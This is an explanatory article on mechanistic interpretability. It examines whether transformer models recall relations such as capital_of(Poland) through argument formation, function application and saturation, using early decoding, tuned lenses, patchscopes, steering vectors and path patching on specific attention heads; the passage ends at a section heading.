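# Argument formation, function application and saturation in how transformers recall relations

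## The three-stage claim and the parts of a transformer it refers to

Argument formation, function application and saturation are three successive stages in how some transformer language models recall a relation, such as the one between a country and its capital. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It passes text through a stack of layers and predicts what comes next. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, examined what the model would predict if the stack ended early. They often found that the same wrong answer appeared before the right one. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks.

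The running example is the question "What is the capital of Poland?" The prompt is "one-shot", meaning that it contains one solved example, here the same question about France with the answer "Paris". The question about Poland follows, and the prompt ends with "A:". Written as a function, the relation is capital_of(Poland) = Warsaw, where "Poland" is the argument and "Warsaw" is the answer.

According to the three-stage claim, the model's provisional prediction is unrelated to the question for much of the layer stack. It then becomes "Poland" and stays there for a few layers, which is argument formation. A later layer replaces "Poland" with "Warsaw", which is function application. After that the prediction no longer changes, which is saturation.

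The model produces "Poland" before "Warsaw", and this order might reveal how it reaches the answer. *Understanding Emergent Structure in Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides (Pavlick, 2024), contrasts two possibilities. The model might rely on word association, because "Poland", "capital" and "of" occur together in the prompt, and in the training text that combination makes "Warsaw" likely. Or it might infer a function from the France example and apply it to a new input. Word association alone gives no obvious reason for "Poland" to come up on its own first. A model that regularly produces the argument before the answer therefore looks more like one that applies a function, although the order alone is not conclusive.

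### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The published example uses GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model that is very small by present standards. It has 355 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2 Medium* model card. "Warsaw" is a single token in that vocabulary. Longer or rarer words break into several tokens, so a reading from inside the model is sometimes only a fragment of a word.

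The model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token in the prompt and updates it from layer to layer. The three stages concern only the vector at the last position, because the model uses that one to predict the next token. In the Poland prompt, the last token is the colon after "A", so when "Poland" shows up in that vector, it has come from an earlier position. "Warsaw" does not occur in the prompt, so the model has to supply it from what it learned in training.

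The running vector at one position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the token's original embedding (its starting vector) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Layers pass results to one another through the stream, which does no processing itself. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

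Each numbered layer of the stack adds to the stream twice, first through its attention heads and then through its feedforward layer.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head at the last position gives a weight to each position up to and including its own, mixes the contents of those positions' streams according to the weights, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the stream at the last position. In an ordinary transformer, only attention heads can carry "Poland" from the middle of the prompt to the end.

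The feedforward layer (FFN or MLP) handles each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common way to picture it, as a memory of keys and values. The layer compares the incoming vector with thousands of learned patterns, each of which has its own output vector. The layer's output is the sum of these output vectors, weighted by how strongly each pattern matches. Pavlick's slides give the rule of thumb that attention reads and writes between positions, while feedforward layers bring in information from training.

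Ferrando and colleagues write the two additions as two equations. Let $x^{l}$ be the residual stream at one position after layer $l$, and let $X^{l-1}$ stand for the streams at that position and all earlier ones after the layer before. Then

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{l} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l}(X^{l-1})$$

$$x^{l} = x_{\text{mid}}^{l} + \text{FFN}^{l}(x_{\text{mid}}^{l})$$

Both equations omit the normalisation step that rescales the vector before it enters each sublayer. The term $\text{FFN}^{l}(x_{\text{mid}}^{l})$ is the update vector of layer $l$, which Merullo and colleagues call the "o vector". Much of the later argument depends on this term.

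After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector $x$ at the last position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The matrix contains a direction $u_w$ for every token $w$, and the logit of $w$ is the dot product $x \cdot u_w$, ignoring the final normalisation. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Since $x$ is a sum and the dot product is linear, each logit is also a sum, and every attention head and feedforward layer contributes a separate amount to the logits of "Warsaw" and "Poland".

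The additive structure also lets researchers interpret the intermediate layers. An intermediate layer's vector has the same number of dimensions as the final layer's, so researchers can apply the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to it and see which tokens score highest. This method is called early decoding or the logit lens.

### The trace of the Poland prompt

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23. The first version of Merullo and colleagues' paper lists the following top tokens for the Poland prompt, decoded from the last position after each layer.

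| Layers | Top token at the last position | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "(" | |
| 1–5 | "A" | |
| 6 | "No" | |
| 7 | "C" | |
| 8–11 | "A" | |
| 12 | "Unknown" | |
| 13 | "C" | |
| 14 | "St" | |
| 15–18 | "Poland" | Argument formation |
| 19 | "Warsaw" | Function application |
| 20–23 | "Warsaw" | Saturation |

For more than half of the layers, the decoded tokens are readable but don't help explain the computation. Tokens such as "A" and "No" have no apparent connection to Poland or to capitals. Merullo and colleagues report no movement on the words of interest in the first several layers, a stretch Pavlick later labelled "early preparation" in slides. "Poland" may also have been climbing through the ranking for several layers before it reached first place at layer 15, but a list of each layer's top token would not show this.

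The switch at layer 19 is easier to pin down, because it is possible to decode the stream between the two additions. After the attention heads of layer 19 have added their output, the top token is still "Poland". After the feedforward layer has added its own, the top token is "Warsaw". In terms of the logits, and again leaving the normalisation aside, the update vector of layer 19 has to satisfy

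$$\text{FFN}^{19} \cdot (u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{Poland}}) > x_{\text{mid}}^{19} \cdot (u_{\text{Poland}} - u_{\text{Warsaw}})$$

The left side is how much the update raises the score of "Warsaw" relative to that of "Poland". The right side is how far "Poland" was ahead just before the update. An update can meet this condition by raising the score of "Warsaw", lowering the score of "Poland", or both, and the trace does not show which. Earlier layers may already have narrowed the lead, so layer 19 may not account for the whole change.

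From layer 20 onwards the top token is always "Warsaw". Merullo and colleagues describe saturation as the point where the model "ceases updating the token representation". This is stronger than the trace supports, because the last four layers still add vectors to the stream, though without changing the top token.

### Where the claim comes from

Merullo and colleagues found the pattern by accident while studying a task about coloured objects from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. Each prompt lists some objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one of them. It also includes a solved example whose answer is capitalised, "Silver", so the correct answer to the new question is "Brown", although the prompt contains only "brown". The researchers noticed the stages in the final step, where the model capitalises the colour, and narrowed the study to that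 step.

They then tested three relations. The capitals task covers 248 countries and territories. The uppercasing task uses 200 of the coloured-objects prompts. The past-tense task has 1,567 verbs, in prompts of the form "Today I abolish. Yesterday I". From these they removed every verb whose present and past forms begin with the same token, because the decoded token could not show whether the model was still at the argument or had reached the answer.

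The models ranged from the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to BLOOM, with 176 billion, and included the three larger GPT-2 models and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. In most of them, the argument rose first and the answer then replaced it, at roughly the same relative depth even though the number of layers varied widely. In the paper's account, function application happens about two thirds of the way through the layers. In the Poland trace it comes somewhat later, in the twentieth of 24 layers. The paper's averages include only prompts that the model answered correctly, so they do not show whether failed recall looks different.

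Merullo and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in May 2023 and published it in June 2024 at NAACL, a conference on natural language processing. The title compares the feedforward update to word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed vector. In word2vec, adding the same offset to different countries' vectors leads to the vectors of their capitals. Merullo and colleagues call the feedforward update's resemblance to this method "striking" in the preprint.

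The preprint makes a stronger claim in some places than in others. The abstract says that models "sometimes exploit" the mechanism, and the discussion calls it partially responsible for the recall of facts. The list of findings goes further, saying that to compute the capital, models "must first surface the argument x in earlier layers". One clear case of correct recall in which the argument never surfaces would refute this stronger claim, but not the claim that models sometimes use the mechanism.

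### What the trace leaves open

A list of decoded tokens shows the order of events but not which components are behind each one. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) started from this gap in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, asking how the model picks the argument out of the prompt and passes it on, and what "function application" is as an operation on vectors. They first repeated the decoding on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, using 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of X is" without a solved example beforehand. The country became noticeable at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. The order therefore does not depend on the question-and-answer format or on the France example, at least for capitals in that model.

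It is harder to establish whether the stages are steps in the computation or only signals that a decoder can read. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, restate the original finding as a "crossover" from x to y and concede that decoded signals do not by themselves guarantee causal use. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, give a reason not to rely on the Poland trace alone. They gave Google's Gemma-3-4B prompts that call for two facts in a row, such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. At the last position, one of their decoders read "Texas" and then "Austin", much like "Poland" and then "Warsaw". Yet when they edited the state or country at that position, they found that the model was not using it there. Edits at the city's own position could redirect the answer in 92 to 98 per cent of cases. The finding does not carry over directly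 to the Poland trace, because "Texas" is an intermediate result whereas "Poland" is a word from the prompt, but it shows that a sensible-looking sequence of words at the last position can be a by-product.

A layer can also matter when no relevant word can be decoded from it. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) copied the vector at the last position from one prompt into another instead of decoding it. In the middle layers of four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, a vector from a prompt about the language of France made the model answer "French" to a question about the capital of France. A vector from a prompt about the capital of Japan began to produce "Tokyo" only 10 to 16 layers later. So the last position carried the relation well before it carried anything specific to the country. If GPT-2 Medium works similarly, which Agarwal did not test, the layers that decode to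 "A" and "No" may be where the last position comes to carry "capital of". The experiment does not show whether the information that arrives later is the argument or the answer, since a vector holding either "Japan" or "Tokyo" could lead to the output "Tokyo".

Merullo and colleagues describe a core challenge of the field as determining whether a model actually uses the information that researchers find in it. They tried to address this with interventions in which they saved the update vector from one prompt and added it when the model processed unrelated prompts.

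Capitals, uppercasing and past tenses are relations in which each argument usually has one correct answer. Pavlick warns in her slides that the sequence does not necessarily extend to relations where one argument has several answers or several arguments share one. Khandelwal and Pavlick found similar unevenness in two-step questions. When Meta's Llama 3 goes from an English word to its antonym and then to the Spanish for that antonym, the antonym is clearly readable along the way, but when it goes from a film to the year its director was born, the director never becomes readable, even when the model answers correctly.

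## How the stages are read from intermediate layers

Early decoding, the method behind the Poland trace, goes back to nostalgebraist's 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, which found that the predictions decoded from GPT-2's layers get steadily closer to the final prediction. Merullo and colleagues compare the method to the print statements programmers use to see a value partway through a calculation.

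Let $x^{l}$ be the vector at the last position after layer $l$, $N$ the final normalisation and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. The decoded logits $z^{l}$, by which researchers rank the tokens, and the decoded probabilities $p^{l}$ are

$$z^{l} = W_U\,N(x^{l}), \qquad p^{l} = \text{softmax}(z^{l})$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out what this leaves out. Let $\Delta^{k}$ be everything that layer $k$ adds to the stream, and let $L$ be the last layer. Then the model's real output logits are

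$$z = W_U\,N\Big(x^{l} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} \Delta^{k}\Big)$$

Early decoding sets the sum of the remaining layers' contributions to zero. After the last layer, no layers remain, so the reading is the model's actual prediction. At layer 15 of GPT-2 Medium, the reading is the prediction the model would make if the remaining eight layers added nothing, which never happens in normal use.

Merullo and colleagues describe the top token as "currently being represented" in the residual stream, which means only that it ranks first. The same vector also gives every other token in the vocabulary a score, and the second-highest score may be only slightly lower.

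### Ranks, probabilities and the crossing layer

Merullo and colleagues mostly plot reciprocal rank, which is one divided by a token's place in the decoded ranking, so first place gives 1 and tenth place gives 0.1. Across the layers, the argument's curve rises and then falls while the answer's curve rises, so the two form an X. The crossing layer is the first layer at which the answer ranks above the argument.

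In this example with invented numbers, a model has six layers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "Poland", "Warsaw", "A", "The" and "No". Logits are listed in that order, and pairs of figures are for "Poland" and then "Warsaw".

| Layer | Decoded logits | Rank | Reciprocal rank | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.0, 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 | 4 / 5 | 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.06 |
| 2 | 1.6, 0.5, 1.5, 1.4, 1.0 | 1 / 5 | 1.00 / 0.20 | 0.28 / 0.09 |
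| 3 | 4.0, 1.6, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 | 1 / 2 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.07 |
| 4 | 4.0, 3.9, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 | 1 / 2 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.48 / 0.44 |
| 5 | 4.0, 4.1, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 | 2 / 1 | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
| 6 | 3.0, 7.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 | 2 / 1 | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 0.97 |

For "Poland" at layer 2, the softmax calculation is

$$\frac{e^{1.6}}{e^{1.6}+e^{0.5}+e^{1.5}+e^{1.4}+e^{1.0}} = \frac{4.95}{17.86} \approx 0.28$$

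By rank, argument formation covers layers 2 to 4, function application happens at layer 5, and saturation happens at layer 6. If a token must instead hold more than half of the probability to count as the current prediction, argument formation shrinks to layer 3, neither "Poland" nor "Warsaw" qualifies at layers 4 and 5, and "Warsaw" qualifies only at layer 6. Rank and probability can even move in opposite directions. Between layers 2 and 3, "Warsaw" climbs from fifth place to second while its probability falls from 0.09 to 0.07, because the probability of "Poland" rises so much.

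On a single prompt, both measures put the crossing at the same layer, since the softmax function keeps the tokens in order. Here the crossing is at layer 5, but that layer changes the logit difference very little. The logit of "Warsaw" minus that of "Poland" is −2.4 at layer 3, −0.1 at layer 4, 0.1 at layer 5 and 4.0 at layer 6, so layer 4 closes almost the whole gap and layer 6 creates almost the whole lead. The crossing layer marks where the order changes, but the layers on either side may account for most of the change in the logit difference. Merullo and colleagues also plot this difference for the Poland prompt and describe it as a gradual increase, whereas the top token switches abruptly.

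Reciprocal rank also changes little until a word nears the top, so a long, steady climb can look like a sudden jump. In GPT-2's vocabulary, a word that climbs from 10,000th place to tenth raises its reciprocal rank by only about 0.1, while moving from second place to first raises it by 0.5.

A separate rule marks the start of saturation. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) uses a "settling layer", the earliest layer from which the top token stays the same through the deepest layer. In the example this is layer 5, which is also the crossing layer. The two would differ if "Warsaw" overtook "Poland" while "The" was still ahead of both. The top token's probability can keep changing after the settling layer, here from 0.49 to 0.97, and researchers disagree about what such late changes mean for saturation.

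In real models the choice of threshold can move a boundary by many layers. Zahedi and colleagues decoded the vector at the word "Dallas" in their question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. With one of their decoders, "Texas" ranked highly at layer 6 of the model's 34 but did not reach first place until layer 28.

### Choices that shape the published curves

The averages include only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the answer always ranks first after the last layer, and the end of the X results from this selection. The selection does not require the argument to rise, so that rise is a real finding.

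The filter can also remove useful cases. When Merullo and colleagues left out the solved example about France, GPT-2 Medium's top token was "Poland" at layers 18 to 22 and "The" at layer 23. The model then wrote "The capital of Poland is Warsaw". The argument had appeared in the intermediate layers and the model gave the right capital, but the prompt counted as a failure because the next token was not "Warsaw". By this standard, GPT-2 Medium scores 5.6 per cent on capitals without a solved example.

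Averaging can also hide differences between prompts. A mean reciprocal rank of 0.5 for the argument could mean that it ranked second on every prompt, or that it ranked first on half of them and near the bottom on the rest. Merullo and colleagues suspect a mixture like this for noun plurals, where the argument seems to surface only some of the time.

When results are averaged over prompts, rank and probability can also differ on which word is ahead. Suppose that at some layer one prompt has the answer first, with probability 0.90, and the argument second, with 0.05. Another prompt has the argument first, with 0.30, and the answer third, with 0.20. The argument leads on mean reciprocal rank, 0.75 to 0.67, but the answer leads on mean probability, 0.55 to 0.175, so the crossing has happened only by mean probability.

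The curves also track only the first token of each word. The tokenizer used by Merullo and colleagues splits "Purple" into "Pur" and "ple", and "Pur" begins many other words, so a high rank for it is weaker evidence of the colour. Khandelwal and Pavlick drop any example in which two tracked words share a first token, such as "modern" and its Spanish translation "moderno". At each layer they also take the highest reciprocal rank across several positions, so their curves can combine readings from different places in the prompt, while those of Merullo and colleagues cover only the last position.

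Decoding once per layer can miss a whole stage. Merullo and colleagues decode only after each layer's feedforward update, "for simplicity". If the attention heads of layer 10 brought in "Poland" and the feedforward layer of layer 10 replaced it with "Warsaw", the readings would go straight from an unrelated token at layer 9 to "Warsaw" at layer 10. Only a reading between the two sublayers would reveal "Poland". Merullo and colleagues suggest this as a reason the pattern is clearer in models with more layers, which provide more points of measurement. If so, the sharper X in large models does not by itself show that they rely more on the mechanism.

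### Corrected lenses

Belrose and colleagues find that early decoding works reasonably well for GPT-2 but is unreliable for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half of the layers is often the input token at the position being decoded. This is a concern because BLOOM is one of the models in which Merullo and colleagues report the three stages, but it probably does not explain the argument stage. The capitals prompts end in a colon, so a decoder that repeated its input would give the colon, not the country.

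Belrose and colleagues also measured bias, meaning how much the decoder systematically favours some words compared with the model's final predictions. For GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the bias between the final predictions of a very small and a much larger model from another family, Pythia, was 0.0068 bits.

They point to two causes. Later layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average, and early decoding leaves it out. Different layers may also encode the same information in different directions, which they call representational drift. Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer:

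$$\text{TunedLens}^{l}(x^{l}) = W_U\,N(A^{l}x^{l} + b^{l})$$

The vector $b^{l}$ makes up for the missing average, and the matrix $A^{l}$ translates the layer's directions into those of the final layer. Belrose and colleagues train both to make the decoded probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible, without using the correct answers. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than plain early decoding and was much less biased. When they removed the directions that most influenced the lens's readings, the model's own output also tended to change disproportionately.

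This correction has a drawback for studying the three stages. It is trained to predict the model's final output, "Warsaw", which does not necessarily make it better at showing "Poland", the argument that comes before it.

Zahedi and colleagues use another correction, the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change at one layer would alter the output, averaged over many prompts, and uses this to find the direction that most raises a given word's score. In the lower layers of Gemma-3-4B, this direction is almost unrelated to the same word's direction in the unembedding matrix. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 0.06 at layer 8 and 0.79 at layer 33. Early decoding could easily miss information that lies along these lower-layer directions.

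The Jacobian lens reveals an answer only a layer or two earlier than plain early decoding. It can also miss words that are plainly present. At layer 4, for example, words from an antonym task rank only about 200th at their own positions.

### Steering towards answers that cannot be decoded

*PatchLens* (2026) warns that what a model relies on later may not appear as a top-ranked token. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested how often this happens on 12 tasks, including capital cities, past tenses and capitalisation. The tests used six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, namely the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral.

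For each task, Nadaf built a steering vector, which pushes the model towards performing the task, by averaging the vector at the last position over 15 prompts with solved examples and subtracting the average over the same 15 questions without examples. Nadaf then added the steering vector to the last position of new questions without examples, at various strengths and layers. For most tasks, steering counted as successful on a question if the right answer appeared within the first five generated tokens.

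Separately, Nadaf applied early decoding to questions without examples or steering, and checked how often the answer's first token was among the ten top-ranked tokens. A task counted as steerable or decodable in a model if the success rate at the best layer exceeded 10 per cent.

Nadaf expected to find answers that could be decoded but not steered towards. Only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model fit this pattern. Both methods worked in 58, only steering worked in 10, and neither worked in one. In the headline contrast, steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only at layers 28 to 32. Across all combinations where Nadaf could measure both, the median gap between the best steering layer and the first readable layer was 12 layers.

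The results for capitals vary greatly between models. The steering figures are for the best prompt wording, layer and strength.

| Model | Capital in decoded top ten, best layer | Correct with steering | Correct with no examples or steering | Correct with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 6% | 88% | 8% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 instruct | 33% | 98% | 14% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 base | 93% | 98% | 42% | 100% |
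| Gemma 2 instruct | 82% | 100% | 53% | 100% |
| Mistral base | 30% | 48% | 14% | 18% |
| Mistral instruct | 6% | 54% | 2% | 10% |

Early decoding finds the capital most often in the two Gemma models, which are also the most likely to name it without help. The base version of Llama names it only 8 per cent of the time, so the capital unsurprisingly seldom appears in its layers. The gap between 6 and 88 per cent is between runs in which the model mostly does not output the capital and runs in which it does. Merullo and colleagues decoded prompts that the model went on to answer correctly, so the answer had to be readable by the last layer.

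Nadaf also decoded the steered runs. In the base version of Llama, the capital was in the top ten in at most 8 per cent of cases. This is odd, because decoding the last layer gives the model's prediction for the next token. If the figure describes the same runs as the 88 per cent success rate, then either the capital usually came after some other token, or Nadaf checked for the wrong form of the word, such as one without the leading space. In either case, the result would not show that early decoding can miss "Warsaw" when the model is about to output it.

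Nadaf then tried stronger decoders. A tuned lens closed only 1 of 14 gaps, which include cases missing from the main tally of 10. This lens could rescale and shift each coordinate of the vector but, unlike the matrix used by Belrose and colleagues, could not mix coordinates, so its failure is weaker evidence about representational drift.

A small neural network trained to predict the answer closed 5 of the 10 gaps in the main tally. To rule out memorisation, Nadaf compared it with an identical network trained on shuffled answers. One of the five successes was in the base version of Llama. At layer 2, the network had the right capital in its top ten 40 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for the shuffled version. This result is hard to interpret because Nadaf tested the network on countries that it had not seen in training, and since each country has its own capital, most of the right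 answers would not have appeared in training either.

The steering vectors do not seem to contain answers. When Nadaf decoded them, the top tokens were fragments such as "deo" and "aday", even for tasks where steering succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Nadaf concludes that the vectors carry an instruction to perform the task. This fits Agarwal's finding that the last position carries the relation well before it carries anything specific to the country. When Nadaf adds a vector at layer 4 of Llama, the model still has 28 layers in which to fetch the country and find its capital. The answer therefore becomes readable many layers after steering works because the model has not yet computed "Warsaw" at the earlier layer.

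A stage boundary marks the layer at which something becomes readable in terms of the vocabulary, but the model may have computed it somewhat earlier in another form. At the switch in layer 19 of GPT-2 Medium, the feedforward layer may retrieve "Warsaw" from what the model learned in training, or it may take an answer already present in another form and turn it towards the direction that the unembedding matrix maps to that word. Early decoding gives the same reading in both cases.

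### Patchscopes and interventions

Patchscopes are a second way to read a vector, and they use the model itself as the decoder. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) run the model on a prompt that repeats arbitrary tokens, in the form "cat → cat; 12 → 12; ?". During the run, they replace the vector at the question mark with the one they want to read, then continue through the remaining layers. The repetitions make the model more likely to output the token that the inserted vector stands for.

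They tested the method on four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters, including GPT-J, which Merullo and colleagues also studied. From layer 10 onwards, it recovered the model's final prediction more often than either early decoding or a tuned lens, with gains of up to 98 per cent at layers 18 to 22. All the methods did poorly in the first ten layers.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the insertion can add information that the inserted vector lacked. A vector that contains "Poland" and the relation "capital of" might be decoded as "Warsaw" because those later layers retrieved the capital. A patchscope can therefore make an answer seem to form at an earlier layer than it does, while early decoding can make it seem to form later.

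Findings are somewhat more credible when the two methods agree. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated their two-step experiments with a patchscope and report similar findings, although the link between a model's word vectors and its readable intermediate steps was weaker. They also moved vectors from one prompt to another, and for some tasks this changed the answers more when the intermediate word had been clearly readable.

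In prompts asking for capitals, Zahedi and colleagues added the unembedding direction of a different capital to the vector at the last position. When they did this at layer 7 of 34 or later, that capital became the top prediction in at least 90 per cent of cases. So the directions that early decoding measures do affect the output, even when they are added at an early layer. However, the added vector was as long as the original, so it was a much stronger signal than that of a word that only just ranks first.

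## Argument formation: how the argument reaches the last position

In the Poland prompt, "Poland" comes several tokens before the final colon, and only attention heads can move it to the last position. To explain argument formation, researchers have to find which heads move the country, how those heads select it from the prompt, and why it then outranks every other word.

A head raises "Poland" at the last position only if it attends to the right token and also writes a vector that the unembedding matrix maps to "Poland". Let $x_j$ be the normalised stream that the head reads at position $j$, $\alpha_j$ the fraction of its attention that goes there, and $W_{OV}$ the matrix that transforms what it reads. The head's output $a$, and the amount it adds to the logit of "Poland", are

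$$a = \sum_j \alpha_j\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad a \cdot u_{\text{Poland}}$$

again leaving the final normalisation aside. A head can attend to "Poland" and still write something else, such as the name of the capital.

Lv and colleagues searched for these heads in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 heads in each layer. Their 225 prompts combine 15 sentence templates with 15 country-capital pairs. The countries are all well known, such as China, France and Egypt, and each prompt mentions only one of them.

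### Path patching

Their main tool was path patching, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced to study how GPT-2 Small completes sentences about two people. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John hands someone a drink, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Path patching measures how much a head contributes directly to the output, excluding its influence through other heads. For a prompt about the capital of France, it works as follows.

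1. Run the model on the prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run the model on the same kind of prompt with other countries, and average the output of the head under test.
3. Run the France prompt again, but replace that head's output at the last position with the average. Keep all other heads at their saved values, and let the feedforward layers recompute.
4. Compare the logit of "Paris" with its value in the first run.

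To measure the head's effect on another head instead of on the final logits, researchers save the input the second head would have received in step 3 and insert it in one more run.

Lv and colleagues measure how far the capital's logit is above the average logit across the vocabulary, and report the percentage change after patching. If the capital is 10 points above the average in the normal run and 8 points above it after patching, the head's score is −20 per cent. A large drop means the country-specific part of the head's output was helping the model predict the right capital.

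A large drop doesn't show what the head wrote. Because the feedforward layers recompute, a head that writes only "France" can get the same high score as one that writes "Paris", if a later feedforward layer turns "France" into "Paris". The average also keeps whatever the prompts have in common, so a head that only signals "a capital comes next" would get a very low score.

The score also does not show that the head is necessary. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 Small that copy names only when the usual heads are disabled. Path patching holds the other heads fixed, so they cannot compensate during the test.

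### Two heads in GPT-2 Small

L9H8 (layer 9, head 8) and L10H0 (layer 10, head 0) had the largest positive effects. Both attend mainly to the country. To check whether they also copy it, Lv and colleagues compared each head's attention to the country with the dot product of its output and the country's unembedding vector. The correlation was 0.77 for L9H8 and 0.90 for L10H0, so each head pushes the last position more strongly towards "France" when it attends more to "France".

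Squaring these correlations shows that attention accounts for about 59% of the variation in how strongly L9H8 writes the country, and about 81% for L10H0. The test measures only the country's direction, so it doesn't rule out that a head also writes the capital.

Wang and colleagues had already identified L10H0 as one of three "name mover" heads, which attend to a person's name and copy it to the last position. They multiplied the residual stream at a name by each head's $W_{OV}$ matrix and decoded the result. For all three heads, the name was among the top five tokens in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. L10H0 therefore seems to be a general copying head that the model also uses for countries.

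L9H8 is more specialised than L10H0. When Lv and colleagues switched to prompts about which company developed a product, L10H0 stayed active but L9H8 did not. In that task the developer's name became noticeable at layer 8, two layers before L10H0 acts, so L10H0 cannot have supplied the argument for that step. Lv and colleagues call L10H0 both an "argument passer" and an amplifier of whatever is already prominent in the residual stream. The second description fits this case better.

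The timing is easier to reconcile for capitals. The country becomes noticeable at layer 9, where head L9H8 acts. Head L10H0 acts in the attention sublayer of layer 10. The country is still ahead of the capital after that sublayer, but the capital overtakes it in the feedforward sublayer. Argument formation therefore ends in layer 10's attention sublayer, and function application begins in its feedforward sublayer.

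### Capitals inside the attention heads

Argument formation and function application overlap in L9H8. Lv and colleagues took the residual stream at the country's position as it enters layer 9, multiplied it by the head's $W_{OV}$ matrix and decoded the result. Correct capitals appeared among the top five tokens. Some appeared even when they used the country's starting embedding, which no layer had yet processed, so the head's own weights must contain part of the mapping from countries to capitals.

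The model applies part of the function during argument formation. Head L9H8 moves the country to the last position, along with some evidence for the capital. At the end of layer 9 the country still ranks above the capital, so early decoding shows only argument formation, although function application has already begun.

Other models have many heads of this kind. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, looked for them without running any prompts. For each head they computed a matrix that scores how strongly each input token promotes each output token:

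$$M = E\, W_{OV}\, U$$

Here $E$ holds the input embeddings, passed through the first feedforward layer in most of the models, and $U$ is the unembedding matrix. A head counts as mapping countries to capitals if the right capital is among the 10 highest-scoring tokens (25 for Llama, which has a larger vocabulary) for at least 15 per cent of countries.

They then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position and asked the model to complete "The capital of X is". They went down the ranking and stopped early if accuracy reached zero, so the number of heads they removed differs from the number that met the 15 per cent threshold.

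| Model | Heads that map countries to capitals | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy after removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 60 | 38 | 88% | 0% | 86% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 26 | 45 | 97% | 0% | 96% |
| Pythia 12B | 31 | 75 | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 19 | 89% | 22% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26 | 118 | 84% | 29% | 85% |

These heads clearly matter for recalling capitals, and removing them barely changed accuracy on the control tasks, but it is less clear which part of their output matters. Setting a head to zero removes everything it writes, so if these heads resemble L9H8, the experiment removed both the country and the capital. The controls don't settle which of the two mattered. Elhelo and Geva chose control tasks that share few heads with the capitals task, so they probably didn't include other questions about countries.

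### How the heads find the right country

The prompts in Lv et al. each contain one country, so a head that attends to any country would succeed. The Poland prompt is harder because it also contains "France", and a head that copied "France" instead of "Poland" would lead the model towards "Paris".

The best evidence on how a model makes this kind of choice comes from the coloured-objects task, in which GPT-2 Medium must name the colour of one of three objects. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used path patching to trace the process backwards from the answer. Heads in layers 15 to 19 copy a colour to the last position. What they attend to depends on "content gatherer" heads in layers 11 to 13, which have already brought information about the question, mainly the object's name, there.

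Blocking the content gatherers' attention to the question lowered accuracy from 49.6 to 35 per cent, close to chance for a choice among three colours. Blocking three random heads from the same layers left it at 49.9 per cent. The heads that fetch a word can therefore depend on what other heads brought to the last position some layers earlier.

Something similar may happen with capitals. If "capital of" reaches the last position before the country does, as Agarwal's experiments suggest, later heads could use it to find the country in the current question. Lv and colleagues tried to trace what directs L9H8 and L10H0 to the country, but found only scattered heads, each with a minimal effect. They suspect that there are several redundant routes, so patching one changes little.

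*Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of multilingual recall, found that blocking attention from the last position to either the subject or the relation words hurt recall most in layers 10 to 20, for both English and non-English prompts. This confirms that both kinds of information reach the last position through attention, but this range of layers is too wide to show which arrives first.

### Does the next feedforward layer amplify the country?

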